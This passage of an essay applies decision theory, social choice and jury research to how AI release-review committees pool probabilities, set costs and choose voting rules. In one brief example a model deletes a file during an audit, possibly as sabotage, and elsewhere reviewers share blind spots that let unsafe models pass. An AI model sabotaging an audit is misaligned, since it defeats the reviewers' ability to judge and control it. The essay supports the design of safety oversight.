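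Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling when reviewers have private evidence. If reviewers share a prior, dividing each reviewer's odds by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of what that reviewer learned. The group then multiplies the prior odds by all of these ratios. If three reviewers started from a prior of 5% and reached 0.2%, 0.5% and 3% using independent bodies of evidence, the combined probability would be about 0.01%, far below either average.

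Multiplying the reviewers' odds would be dangerous in most release reviews, because the reviewers usually read the same test reports. Multiplying would then count the same clean result once for each reviewer. A committee should therefore list which evidence each reviewer saw before it chooses a formula, and multiply odds only when the reviewers relied on separate evidence.

Even a unanimous opinion can be wrong when people hold private evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each privately draw a ball and put it back. They then judge whether the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who draws a white ball expects the other person to have drawn a black one, so they think an even number is unlikely. If both think it unlikely, an observer can infer that both drew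 white balls and that the number is even.

Something similar could happen in a release review. One reviewer knows that the model can plan an attack but trusts the filters to stop it. Another knows that the filters fail but thinks the model is too weak to plan an attack. Both report a low probability of a successful attack, although together they know enough to block the model. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance", a term it takes from Mongin and Marcus Pivato. No formula for averaging the reviewers' probabilities would reveal the problem, so they should exchange their evidence as well as their numbers.

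Sharing evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's proof that two people with the same prior must assign an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge. If reviewers still differ after a full discussion, they probably started from different priors or interpret the results differently, and averaging their probabilities is a reasonable compromise.

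### Weighting reviewers by past accuracy

Reviewers need not have equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, a widely used method for technical risk assessments, weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts usually answer with a range of values and a middle estimate. Each expert gets a calibration score, which depends on whether the true answers fall inside the ranges as often as they should. A second score measures how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight. The organisers then take a weighted arithmetic average.

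The choice of weights could easily change the committee's decision in this example. With equal weights, the reviewer at 3% has a third of the weight and the model stays on hold. If that reviewer's weight fell below about a quarter and the other two shared the rest equally, the average would drop below 1% and the committee would clear the model.

Reviewers' accuracy is hard to measure at these probabilities. If 3% is the right figure for a type of model, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 such models is unsafe. Organisers would therefore need to know the true state of roughly 100 models before they could confidently prefer a reviewer who says 0.2% to one who says 3%. They can get answers sooner by asking reviewers related questions, such as how many attacks a safeguard will resist next week or which models in a blind test contain a planted fault. But a reviewer who predicts attack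 rates well may still be poor at judging what the attacks could do.

### Combining costs

Disagreement about costs needs different treatment. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that when two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken, but tastes cannot be wrong. Reviewers can look for evidence about p, but no test will show how many weeks of delay are worth accepting to avoid a disaster.

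The mean of 250, 1,000 and 5,000 is about 2,083, which gives a clearance line of 0.48%, so a model at 0.5% gets no verdict. The median is 1,000, which gives a line of 1%, so the same model is cleared.

Reviewers can gain more by exaggerating if they know the committee will use the mean. If the reviewer at 5,000 said 50,000 instead, the mean would jump to about 17,000 and the clearance line would fall to 0.06%. A reviewer who wanted the model released could lower the mean only to 2,000 by changing 250 to zero. That is just enough to clear a model at 0.5%, but it moves the mean much less than exaggerating upward does. Averaging the clearance lines instead would give permissive reviewers the advantage. The three lines average 1.7%, and if the most permissive reviewer claimed an F of 10, which gives a line of 100%, the average would rise to 34%.

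The median removes the temptation to exaggerate. The reviewer at 5,000 would like the group's figure to be higher, but it stays at 1,000 however much they exaggerate. They could move it only by going below 1,000, which would lower it. The reverse holds for the reviewer at 250. The committee also gets the same clearance line whether it takes the median of the reviewers' costs and converts that to a line, or takes the median of their individual lines.

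The median's weakness is that it ignores strong minority concerns even when they are honest. It would stay the same even if the most cautious reviewer had good evidence that a false clearance could do a million units of harm. A person who is unsure how much harm a release might cause should still average the possible values of F, as advised earlier. A committee should discuss the factual part of F like any other evidence and use the median for the remaining differences in values.

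### When a group can add up its risk tolerance

Business partners who share a gamble can add their risk tolerances. A person's risk tolerance is roughly the largest amount R for which they would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R. Suppose three partners have tolerances of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. If they split gains and losses in proportion to their tolerances, they can accept an even chance of winning $6 million or losing $3 million, because each partner's share is a gamble they would just accept alone. The group's tolerance is therefore $6 million, which makes it bolder than any of its members.

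This rule comes from Robert Wilson's 1968 work on syndicates, groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius returned to the question in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981), and Pratt and Zeckhauser also treat it as a problem about money. The members must divide the payoff efficiently, meaning that no other split would be better for all of them. Even if they disagree about probabilities, the group acts like a single rational person when each member's risk tolerance changes with wealth at the same constant rate, which may be zero. Some other groups also act this way. For example, such a group still acts like a single rational person after someone with any attitude to risk joins, provided the new member already shares its combined beliefs.

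Even then, the sum can fall when one person becomes more tolerant of risk. Each person's tolerance may depend on their share of the wealth, which in turn depends on everyone's tolerance. *Collective risk aversion* (2013) shows that this can happen in a two-person household at some levels of total wealth.

Release reviewers don't meet Wilson's conditions, because most of the harm from a false clearance falls on other people and so can't be divided among the reviewers. If they added up their risk tolerances, a committee of twelve would accept far more risk than a committee of three, although the danger to the public would be the same. In a syndicate whose members have constant risk tolerances, each member's beliefs also count in proportion to their tolerance, since more tolerant members take more of the risk. In a release review, this weighting would give the most risk-tolerant reviewer the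 most influence over a question of fact.

### Why averaging both can overrule everyone

Suppose a two-member committee averages both the probability p and the loss F. One member thinks p is 0.1% and F is 5,000, so clearing the model has an expected loss of 5. The other thinks p is 3% and F is 250, which gives 7.5. Both would clear the model, since holding it has a loss of 10. But their average p is 1.55% and their average F is 2,625, which gives an expected loss of about 41, so the committee would hold a model that both members want to clear. Averaging the probabilities in log odds instead would reduce the expected loss to about 15, which is still more than 10.

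The problem is general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups that derive their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only if its rule for beliefs is dictatorial, meaning that it always adopts one person's probabilities.

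Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. He required the group to obey the same axioms of rational choice as its members and to follow their unanimous preferences. If the group has to follow only unanimous strict preferences, one member must dictate either the group's probabilities or its utilities. Under a stronger version that also covers unanimous indifference, no rule can meet the requirements. The theorem assumes that members differ enough in both beliefs and values.

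According to Mongin, most writers on the subject would give up the requirement to follow unanimous preferences. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a famous example of why. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying. Each believes he has an 85% chance of winning, so the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for him, and both prefer to fight. Yet whoever wins, the average utility of the two men will be −2. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

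The two reviewers who wanted to clear the model also agree for incompatible reasons. The first thinks the model is almost certainly safe, and the second thinks a false clearance would not be very bad. If the second is right about the probability that the model is unsafe and the first is right about the harm, clearing it has an expected loss of 150. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the committee should clear the model.

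Gilboa and colleagues propose requiring a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average probabilities and utilities separately again, and in fact both must be weighted sums of the members'. They credit the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with a similar example about experts, in which he considered the averages a better guide than the experts' unanimous choice.

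Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds a remaining flaw: a group's decision can depend on whether it averages beliefs before or after learning something new. In his version of the duel, one man doesn't mind dying and may have a better weapon, but both men then learn that he doesn't have it. If the group averages their beliefs after this news, it gives his opponent a 72% chance of winning and opposes the duel. If it averages first and then updates, it gives the opponent an 83% chance and favours the duel. The order barely affected the release example. Dietrich proves that, under a weaker unanimity condition, a group avoids such inconsistencies only by averaging utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically.

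### Reviewers estimate and an accountable body sets the costs

A release review can avoid most of this difficulty if all members use the same loss table. With F fixed at 1,000, if every reviewer puts p below 1%, the average is also below 1%, whether they average the probabilities or the log odds, so averaging can never overrule a unanimous verdict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a more general result by Danan and colleagues. If a group must follow unanimous preferences whenever its members have the same tastes, every probability it considers must be a weighted average of probabilities that its members consider. Complementary ignorance can still mislead such a group, so its members have to share their evidence.

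Reviewers should therefore estimate only the probability that a model is unsafe. Before testing starts, a body that answers to the public should decide how much weight to give each kind of wrong or missing verdict. It should also set the limit that defines an unsafe model and the formula for pooling the probabilities, since either could decide a close case. After discussing the evidence, each reviewer writes down a probability and the reasons for it. The committee pools the probabilities and compares the result with the thresholds that follow from the weights. If it also publishes the individual probabilities, outsiders can recalculate the verdict with their own weights.

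Companies have long had a version of this for financial risk. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes a "subscription model", in which a firm declares its attitude to risk, perhaps in its charter. Employees apply that attitude in their decisions, and shareholders accept it by choosing to invest. Smith cites interviews in which executives' risk tolerance was typically about a sixth of the book value of the firm's equity, so a firm with $6 billion of equity would have a tolerance of about $1 billion.

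An AI developer could use the same arrangement to stop individual reviewers from applying their own costs. But a figure based on what shareholders can afford to lose doesn't measure harm to the public, and the people an unsafe model might hurt never agreed to take on the risk. Both are further reasons to let a regulator set a range for F.

### Can reviewers keep the two apart?

One objection is that people consider the consequences when they form probabilities. A reviewer who thinks a false clearance is five times as bad as the official table does may report 2.5% while believing 0.5%. With the official loss of F = 1000, the reported figure gives clearing an expected loss of 25, which matches the reviewer's private calculation of 0.5% times 5,000. If two colleagues honestly report 0.5%, the plain average rises to 1.2% and the committee holds a model it would otherwise have cleared. The log-odds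 average would be 0.9%, and the committee would still clear the model. The plain average therefore protects better against one reviewer's false reassurance but is more vulnerable to this exaggeration.

Reviewers may also do this without noticing. The two cases look the same from the outside, because 0.5% with an F of 5,000 leads to the same choice between clearing and holding as 2.5% with an F of 1,000. Dietrich notes a related difficulty in economics: if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, people's choices no longer reveal what they believe.

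Rewarding accuracy does little to stop reviewers from exaggerating low probabilities. One common scoring rule penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who believes the probability of a disaster is 0.5% but reports 2.5% raises their expected penalty by only 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which won't deter someone who sincerely fears a disaster.

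The harm a mistake could do also affects judgement before anyone states a probability. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because whether evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model deletes a file during an audit, and the deletion could be sabotage or an honest error. A reviewer who worries more about false clearances will be quicker to record a failure, and in the worked example a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by seven. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave acceptance to others. That helps if the reviewer reports how likely sabotage is instead of choosing a label, but someone still has to decide which transcripts deserve a closer look.

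The separation will therefore be imperfect, but still better than a bare vote. Colleagues can ask a reviewer who says 2.5% what evidence supports it. If the reviewer can only answer that the stakes are high, the disagreement is about costs. The committee should give that reviewer another way to raise it, such as a written statement to the body that sets F. Reviewers who have no legitimate way to object to the costs are more likely to adjust the probability they report instead.

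## Voting rules for clearing, blocking and reaching no verdict

A committee can ask reviewers to pass or fail the model instead of giving probabilities, then use a rule fixed beforehand to turn the count into a verdict. Votes are simple to collect, but they hide how strong the evidence was. A reviewer who puts the risk at 0.9% and one who puts it at 0.01% both vote to pass. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) points out that when evidence comes in degrees, no voting procedure can fully reflect its strength. How much a committee loses by voting depends heavily on the rule.

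### Five reviewers and four rules

Suppose five reviewers examine a model independently. Each passes 20% of unsafe models and fails 10% of safe ones. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each fail multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The table shows how often each split of passes and fails occurs and the resulting p, the probability that the model is unsafe, starting from a prior of 5%.

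| Passes out of five | Share of unsafe models | Share of safe models | p after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 0.64% | 33% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.81% | 57% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.045% | 98% |
| 0 | 33% | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The shares follow from the binomial formula. For example, an unsafe model gets exactly four passes with probability 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064.

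The next table applies four rules to these counts, with the usual losses of 1,000 for a false clearance, 50 for a false block and 10 for no verdict. Each cell is the prior probability of that kind of model multiplied by its average loss.

| Rule | Loss from unsafe models | Loss from safe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear on three passes, otherwise block | 0.05 × 57.9 = 2.9 | 0.95 × 0.43 = 0.4 | 3.3 |
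| Clear on five passes, otherwise block | 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.02 | 0.95 × 20.5 = 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Clear on five, block on one or none, otherwise no verdict | 0.05 × 2.94 = 0.15 | 0.95 × 4.11 = 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Clear on four, block on one or none, otherwise no verdict | 0.05 × 9.28 = 0.46 | 0.95 × 0.83 = 0.8 | 1.3 |

In the last row, for example, the average loss for an unsafe model is 1000 × 0.00672 for false clearances plus 10 × 0.256 for missing verdicts, or 9.28.

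Unanimity with a block is the worst of the four rules. Its loss is 19.5, compared with 10 for holding every model without a review. It almost never clears an unsafe model, but at least one of five careful reviewers will raise a false alarm on 41% of safe models, and the rule blocks all of those models. If a single objection leads to a hold instead, the loss falls to 4.1, even though each reviewer has the same power to stop a clearance. A committee that gives its members a veto should therefore first decide whether a veto blocks a model or holds it.

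The simple majority makes most of its mistakes on 3–2 votes. These leave p at 3.6%, so clearing the model has an expected loss of 36, compared with 10 for a hold. The fourth rule clears or blocks only when at least four of the five reviewers agree, and otherwise holds. No other rule based on these votes has a lower expected loss, because this one clears when p is below 1%, blocks when p is above 80%, and holds in between.

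### A blind spot that all five share

Now suppose 10% of unsafe models have a fault that none of the five reviewers can detect, perhaps because they all use the same tools. All five reviewers pass these models. Nothing changes for the other models.

| Rule | Loss without the blind spot | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear on three, otherwise block | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Clear on five, otherwise block | 19.5 | 24.5 |
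| Clear on five, with no verdict | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Clear on four, with no verdict | 1.3 | 6.2 |

The best rule's loss rises almost fivefold, partly because each reviewer now passes 28% of unsafe models, up from 20%. But the loss would still be 5.9 if reviewers caught enough of the visible faults to keep that rate at 20%. In that case, a blind test that scored reviewers one at a time would show no change.

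Requiring five passes instead of four is a poor remedy. It lowers the loss from false clearances by only 0.3, because a model with the hidden fault gets five passes as easily as four, and it adds about 3.1 to the loss from missing verdicts. Because of the blind spot, a unanimous pass is also weaker evidence of safety than a 4–1 vote. After a unanimous pass, p is 0.89%, but after a 4–1 vote it is 0.09%, since the one failure shows that the model doesn't have the hidden fault. If the blind spot covered 12% of unsafe models, p would be nearly 1.1% after a unanimous pass, and the committee should hold the model.

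Replacing one reviewer with someone who lacks the blind spot does nothing under the four-pass rule, because the other four still clear the model. Giving the new reviewer a veto cuts the loss from 6.2 to 2.8. The committee then clears a model only when at least four members pass it and the new reviewer is one of them. This rule catches 80% of the models with hidden faults, but it holds about 15% of safe models instead of 8%.

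In this example, giving one independent reviewer a veto lowers the loss by 3.4 units per model, while requiring unanimity from five similar reviewers raises it by 2.8. The 10% figure is invented, and a committee can't easily measure its own blind spot. But even a blind spot covering 1% of unsafe models would add about 0.5 to the loss under the four-pass rule, more than all its other false clearances combined.

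### Choosing quotas and weights

*Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) defines two families of voting rule. Under a k-rule, the group acts when at least k members vote in favour. Under a weighted voting rule, each member has a weight, and the group acts when the total weight of those in favour reaches a quota.

When reviewers are equally good and independent, the best rule sets two quotas, one for clearing and one for blocking. The committee finds them by calculating p for each vote count and comparing it with the two lines. The quotas depend on the prior as well as the costs.

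| Prior | Passes needed to clear | Passes at which to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 or more | 1 or none |
| 5% | 4 or more | 1 or none |
| 20% | 4 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 50% | 5 | 2 or fewer |

At even odds, the committee should require a unanimous vote to clear but only three fail votes to block. Raising the cost of a false clearance has a similar effect. If that cost were 20,000 instead of 1,000, the clearance line would be 0.05%, and a 4–1 vote would no longer be enough to clear, even from a 5% prior.

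Unanimity also becomes harder to justify as a committee grows. Twelve of these reviewers would all pass a safe model only 28% of the time. With nine reviewers, the costs and the 5% prior give a quota of six passes, so a safe model can still be cleared when three reviewers raise false alarms.

Reviewers who differ in skill should have different weights. For the reviewers above, changing one vote from pass to fail multiplies the odds by 8/0.22, or 36. For a weaker reviewer who fails half of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones, the same change multiplies the odds by only 2.3. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each reviewer's weight should be the logarithm of their factor. This gives the weaker reviewer about a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

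The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived weights of this kind in 1982 for a simpler case, in which a member is equally accurate on both kinds of question. A member who is right with probability a gets a weight proportional to

log[a/(1 − a)]

Under this formula, one member who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan later extended the result to unequal costs and to members whose accuracy depends on the true state, as in a release review. The costs and the prior then change the quota but not the weights, which still depend only on accuracy.

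All of this assumes independence. As with multiplying reviewers' odds, adding up their weights is justified only if they relied on separate evidence.

### Reviews in series and in parallel

A developer may also send a model through several reviews, either in series, where the model must pass every review, or in parallel, where one pass is enough. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz called the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy, and showed in the 1980s that a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also fewer good ones.

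The effect is easy to calculate for two of the reviewers in the example, if a model that isn't cleared goes on hold.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models cleared | Safe models cleared | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% | 11.4 |
| Two in series | 4% | 81% | 4.3 |
| Two in parallel | 36% | 99% | 18.4 |

When a false clearance does this much harm, only reviewing in series is better than holding every model. It takes about 1.9 reviews per model, compared with 1.1 in parallel, because most models are safe and go on to the second reviewer.

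OpenAI's two safety reviews, one before employees use a model and one before the public does, are in series. Any committee whose decision a final approver can veto is also in series with that approver. Parallel reviews are more likely to arise by accident, when a developer can take a failed model to another reviewer and report only the passing result.

### When reviewers vote against their own evidence

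We have assumed so far that reviewers vote honestly, but requiring unanimity to clear a model gives them a reason not to. Suppose a reviewer finds a problem under the rule that clears on five passes and otherwise blocks. Their vote changes the outcome only if all four colleagues pass the model, because a fail from any of them would block it anyway. In that case p is 0.10%, so clearing the model has an expected loss of 1 and blocking it has an expected loss of 50. A reviewer who works this out, and trusts the others to vote honestly, will pass the model despite the problem.

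Economists call this strategic voting. The reviewer wants the same outcome as everyone else and isn't lazy or corrupt. But if all five reason this way, nobody's objection affects the verdict.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the argument to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Conviction corresponds to clearance here, since each is the verdict the rule makes harder to reach. They showed that unanimity can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

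For the release committee, the same method predicts that each reviewer who finds a problem would hide it 44% of the time. Voting is stable only if these reviewers are indifferent between passing and failing the model, and that rate makes them indifferent. In a committee of twelve, each would hide it 75% of the time.

| Committee and rule | Unsafe models cleared | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
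| Five, unanimity, honest votes | 0.03% | 41% |
| Five, unanimity, strategic votes | 5.2% | 25% |
| Five, simple majority | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Twelve, unanimity, strategic votes | 7.3% | 26% |
| Twelve, seven passes to clear | 0.4% | 0.05% |

With five reviewers, strategic voting removes nearly all the protection unanimity was meant to give against clearing unsafe models, and the rule still blocks a quarter of safe ones. With twelve, unanimity clears more unsafe models and blocks more safe ones than majority rule does.

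People may not reason this carefully, and the theory has had mixed results in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information suggested innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' decisions fit the theory less well. A real reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw would also be reluctant to sign a clean report, even if the theory implies that they should.

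Telling reviewers to be honest doesn't remove their incentive to vote against their own evidence, but a better voting rule can. Under the rule that clears on four passes and blocks on one or none, a reviewer who weighs wrong and missing verdicts as the official policy does can't improve the result by voting dishonestly, as long as the others vote honestly. This is because the rule already gives the best verdict for every number of passes.

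### Coughlan's defence of unanimity

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) objected that these models leave out the possibility of a mistrial when jurors can't agree and the discussion that real jurors have before they vote. Coughlan added each feature separately and found general conditions under which honest voting is stable. When jurors vote honestly under these conditions, unanimity makes fewer errors and gives a higher expected utility than any other rule.

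The reasoning changes when a review can end without a verdict, because a reviewer's vote can then matter in two situations. Suppose five reviewers must all pass a model to clear it or all fail it to block it, and any other result gives no verdict. A reviewer who found a problem might hide it to keep a safe model from being held. But if the other four also found problems, hiding it would prevent a correct block.

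With a 5% prior, the second possibility is too rare to remove the temptation to hide a problem. A reviewer finds a problem that all four colleagues miss in 6.2% of reviews, and finds one along with all four in only 1.6%. The temptation disappears if the prior is above about 34%, because a 4–1 vote would then leave p above the clearance line, and a single objection would be a good reason for a hold.

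Coughlan's result about accuracy is easier to reproduce. If every split vote leads to a new panel of five honest reviewers until one panel is unanimous, only about 0.1% of unsafe models would be cleared and about 0.002% of safe ones blocked. But if each split panel adds another 10 units of loss, the average loss is 7.7, nearly all of it from delay. Unanimity with retrials is therefore an excellent rule when errors are the main concern, but it leads to large losses when delay matters too.

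Discussion can help more than retrials, at least when reviewers want the same thing. Li and Suen describe a later version of Coughlan's work in which jurors hold a non-binding straw poll before the vote. If jurors have identical preferences, everyone can reveal what they know under any voting rule, and the formal vote only confirms what the evidence supports. But no voting rule leads them to reveal everything if they are known to have different preferences. For example, a reviewer who privately puts F at 20,000 won't want to clear a model after a 4–1 vote. This reviewer might report a problem despite finding none, to turn the count into 3–2 and get a hold.

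That is another reason to fix one loss table for the whole committee, if reviewers accept it. Li and Suen report that when committee members are unsure of each other's preferences, full disclosure is sometimes possible under a majority rule but not under unanimity. Tim Feddersen also told Chen (2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

Delay may even be useful. In a model that Li and Suen developed with Ettore Damiano, two sides who would reveal nothing in a single vote reveal more when disagreeing means a wait that neither wants, followed by another vote. Both can end up better off than with a single vote, even though they sometimes do have to wait. If reaching no verdict had no downside, committee members would not have this pressure to share what they know.

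### When the committee only advises

Many release committees only advise an executive, who may weigh the errors differently. Wong and colleagues study an advisory committee whose members favour a change more than the decision-maker does. For example, experts may want to hire a candidate when the manager worries about the salary. The manager sees every vote and then makes her own decision.

If the two sides differ too much, the manager ignores the votes. As they move apart, unanimity is the last rule under which the votes can still persuade her. The more cautious she is, the more agreement she needs to see. So a regulator with a high F, advised by a developer's own staff, might reasonably act only on a unanimous pass, even though unanimity would be a poor rule for a committee that made the decision itself.

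The roles may be reversed inside a company, where an executive is often keener to release than the safety reviewers are. By the same logic, the executive might stop only if the reviewers vote almost unanimously to fail the model. The result depends on members having finely graded evidence. Wong and colleagues find that it changes drastically when each member sees only a good or a bad signal, as in the five-reviewer example.

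### How often juries hang, and why

Criminal juries provide the best field evidence on groups that can end without a verdict. *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) reports that in 49 American states, all jurors must agree either to convict or to acquit. Otherwise the jury is hung, and the prosecution may try the defendant again. The exception is Oregon, where ten of twelve votes are enough to acquit but a conviction takes all twelve.

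Most juries agree on a verdict. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) found an average hung-jury rate of 6.2% in 30 large state court districts from 1996 to 1998. Los Angeles County had the highest rate, 14.8%, and Pierce County in Washington State the lowest, 0.1%. In federal criminal trials from 1980 to 1997, the annual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%. Courts count hung juries differently, so these figures are not strictly comparable. *Why Do Hung Juries Hang?* (NIJ Journal, 2004) reported that in a separate sample of 382 trials from four places, 8% of juries failed to agree on any charge and 13% failed to agree on at least one.

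The researchers looked closely at 46 hung juries from that sample and found that most had a more ordinary explanation than the stubborn or prejudiced juror people often blame.

| Main reason | Juries |
|---|---|
| Weak case | 27 |
| Doubts about police witnesses | 7 |
| Concerns that the law was unfair | 7 |
| Complexity | 2 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Poor deliberation was never the main reason juries hung, though it contributed in more than a quarter of the trials. Hung juries also tended to vote early, on average within ten minutes of starting, and their first votes were less likely to show a large majority. Forty-six juries are too few for firm statistics, and the reasons partly reflect the researchers' interpretation. Still, the pattern suggests that if a committee often splits, it should examine its tests before replacing its members.

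Dropping unanimity reduces the number of hung juries. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite an older study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel that found a hung jury rate of 5.6% where juries had to be unanimous and 3.1% where they did not. They also cite an argument by William Neilson and Harold Winter that forcing a verdict raises the chance of a wrong one, and that the harm from those errors has to be weighed against the burden of retrials. The release example is consistent with this argument, since the simple majority always reaches a verdict but has more than twice the loss of the four-pass rule.

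Povilonis defends Oregon's unequal thresholds. A conviction means that the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an acquittal means only that it hasn't, so there is less reason to demand full agreement for an acquittal. The release committee reached similar thresholds at a 50% prior that the model was unsafe, with unanimity to clear and three failures out of five to block. At a 5% prior its thresholds were equal, because the low prior offset the severity of a false clearance. Criminal courts deliberately avoid this adjustment by presuming every defendant innocent, however often earlier defendants were guilty, but release reviewers have no reason to ignore how often earlier models were unsafe.

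Lower quotas also let a majority ignore dissenting members. Louisiana used to allow convictions by nine votes to three, and Povilonis recounts that legislators adopted the rule so that white jurors could outvote Black ones. An Oregon judge raised the opposite concern, that ten white jurors could acquit a white police officer of killing a Black person over the objections of two Black jurors. Povilonis replies that requiring unanimity to acquit would let one prejudiced juror block the acquittal of a Black defendant, which he considers more likely. Both examples are mainly about fairness, but as with the blind spot, the members who are easiest to outvote may be the only ones who see what the rest have missed.

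### What a retrial costs

Povilonis cites an estimate that a trial can cost around $10,000 a day in many American jurisdictions. At that rate, a five-day retrial would add about $50,000. Victims and witnesses also have to go through a trial again, as the NIJ Journal notes. Povilonis argues that defendants bear more of the burden than prosecutors, who get another chance to win.

Many hung juries never lead to a retrial. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues could follow 453 such cases in nine counties. About 32% went to a new jury, 32% ended in a guilty plea, and prosecutors dropped 22%. Of the cases that went to a new jury, 69% ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal, and only 8% in another hung jury. These proportions are almost the same as in ordinary jury trials, although prosecutors had probably dropped many of the weakest cases first.

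So a second panel can often settle what the first could not, but a release review should count both panels' votes. A new jury ignores the first jury's votes. If a release committee did the same, developers would benefit from resubmitting a model until it passed. Suppose one panel fails a model by four votes to one, and a second, independent panel passes it unanimously. The value of p would be 0.003% based on the second vote alone, but it is 2.5% when all ten votes are counted, so the model should stay on hold.

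Twelve jurors all hear the same witnesses, so their votes are not twelve independent tests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model assumes independent signals, so it fits reviewers who run their own tests better than reviewers who all read the same report.

An Arizona court rule from 1995 offers a more promising way to handle a split. It lets the judge ask a deadlocked jury which issues divide it and allow more evidence or argument on them. Judges there have reported that this often avoids a mistrial, though Hannaford-Agor and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. A release committee that splits 3–2 could likewise ask the two dissenters what they found and commission a new test of those findings. In the example, one more pass from an independent sixth reviewer would lower p from 3.6% to 0.8%, enough to clear the model.

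## Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers have to read the transcripts and try the attacks before there is any evidence for a voting rule to combine. How much of this work each reviewer does depends partly on who else is on the committee.

Suppose five reviewers all want the right verdict, and one more audit would be worth 3 units to each of them, or 15 to the group. Running it takes extra work that any reviewer would give up 5 units to avoid. A reviewer who volunteered would lose 5 units to gain 3, so nobody runs the audit. Economists call this free-riding, and it arises because the whole group benefits from evidence that one member has to gather alone.

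### Moving the bar to make people look harder

Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, showed that a group can reduce free-riding by committing beforehand to a slightly different standard of evidence. In his model, members pool their evidence into one score, s, and the group must choose between two options. In a release review, a higher score would point towards safety, and the group would clear the model if the score reached a bar and block it otherwise. For a fixed amount of evidence, the best bar is

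s* = q/2 + ln[l1(1 − γ)/(l2γ)]/(qH)

Here l1 is the loss from clearing an unsafe model, l2 is the loss from blocking a safe one, γ is the prior probability that the model is safe, and ln is the natural logarithm. Unsafe models score 0 on average and safe ones score q. H is the precision of the pooled score (one divided by its variance), so it rises as reviewers gather more evidence.

The first term sets the bar halfway between the two average scores. The second lowers it if the costs and the prior favour clearing, and raises it if they favour blocking. The second term shrinks as H grows, because the prior matters less when the evidence is more precise.

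The next table uses the costs from the worked example (l1 = 1000 and l2 = 50), with q = 1 and H = 10.

| Prior probability of safety | s* | Favoured before any evidence | How Li's rule moves the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.34 | Clearing | Up, making clearance harder |
| 95% | 0.51 | Almost neither | Hardly at all |
| 80% | 0.66 | Blocking | Down, making clearance easier |

In the first and last rows, the group sets a slightly higher bar for its favoured option than the evidence alone would justify. At a 99% prior, reviewers can expect the model to clear even if they do little work. A higher bar makes clearance less certain, so reviewers who don't want to lose a good model have to find better evidence for it.

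At the 99% prior, raising the bar from 0.34 to 0.40 without changing the amount of evidence would increase the expected loss from 2.32 to 2.46, because the group would sometimes block a model that it should clear. But the higher bar also makes additional evidence about 20% more valuable to each reviewer. If reviewers respond by working until more evidence is no longer worth the effort, H rises from 10 to about 10.9 and the expected loss falls to 2.11. Each member then saves 0.21, so a group of five saves 1.05 in total, for extra work equivalent to a loss of only about 0.32.

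The higher bar gives members a reason to work harder only if they expect the group to apply it. The bar means clearing models only up to a probability of about 2.9%, instead of 4.8%, which is the break-even point when a review must either clear or block. But when a model turns out to be at 4%, every member would rather clear it than apply the bar.

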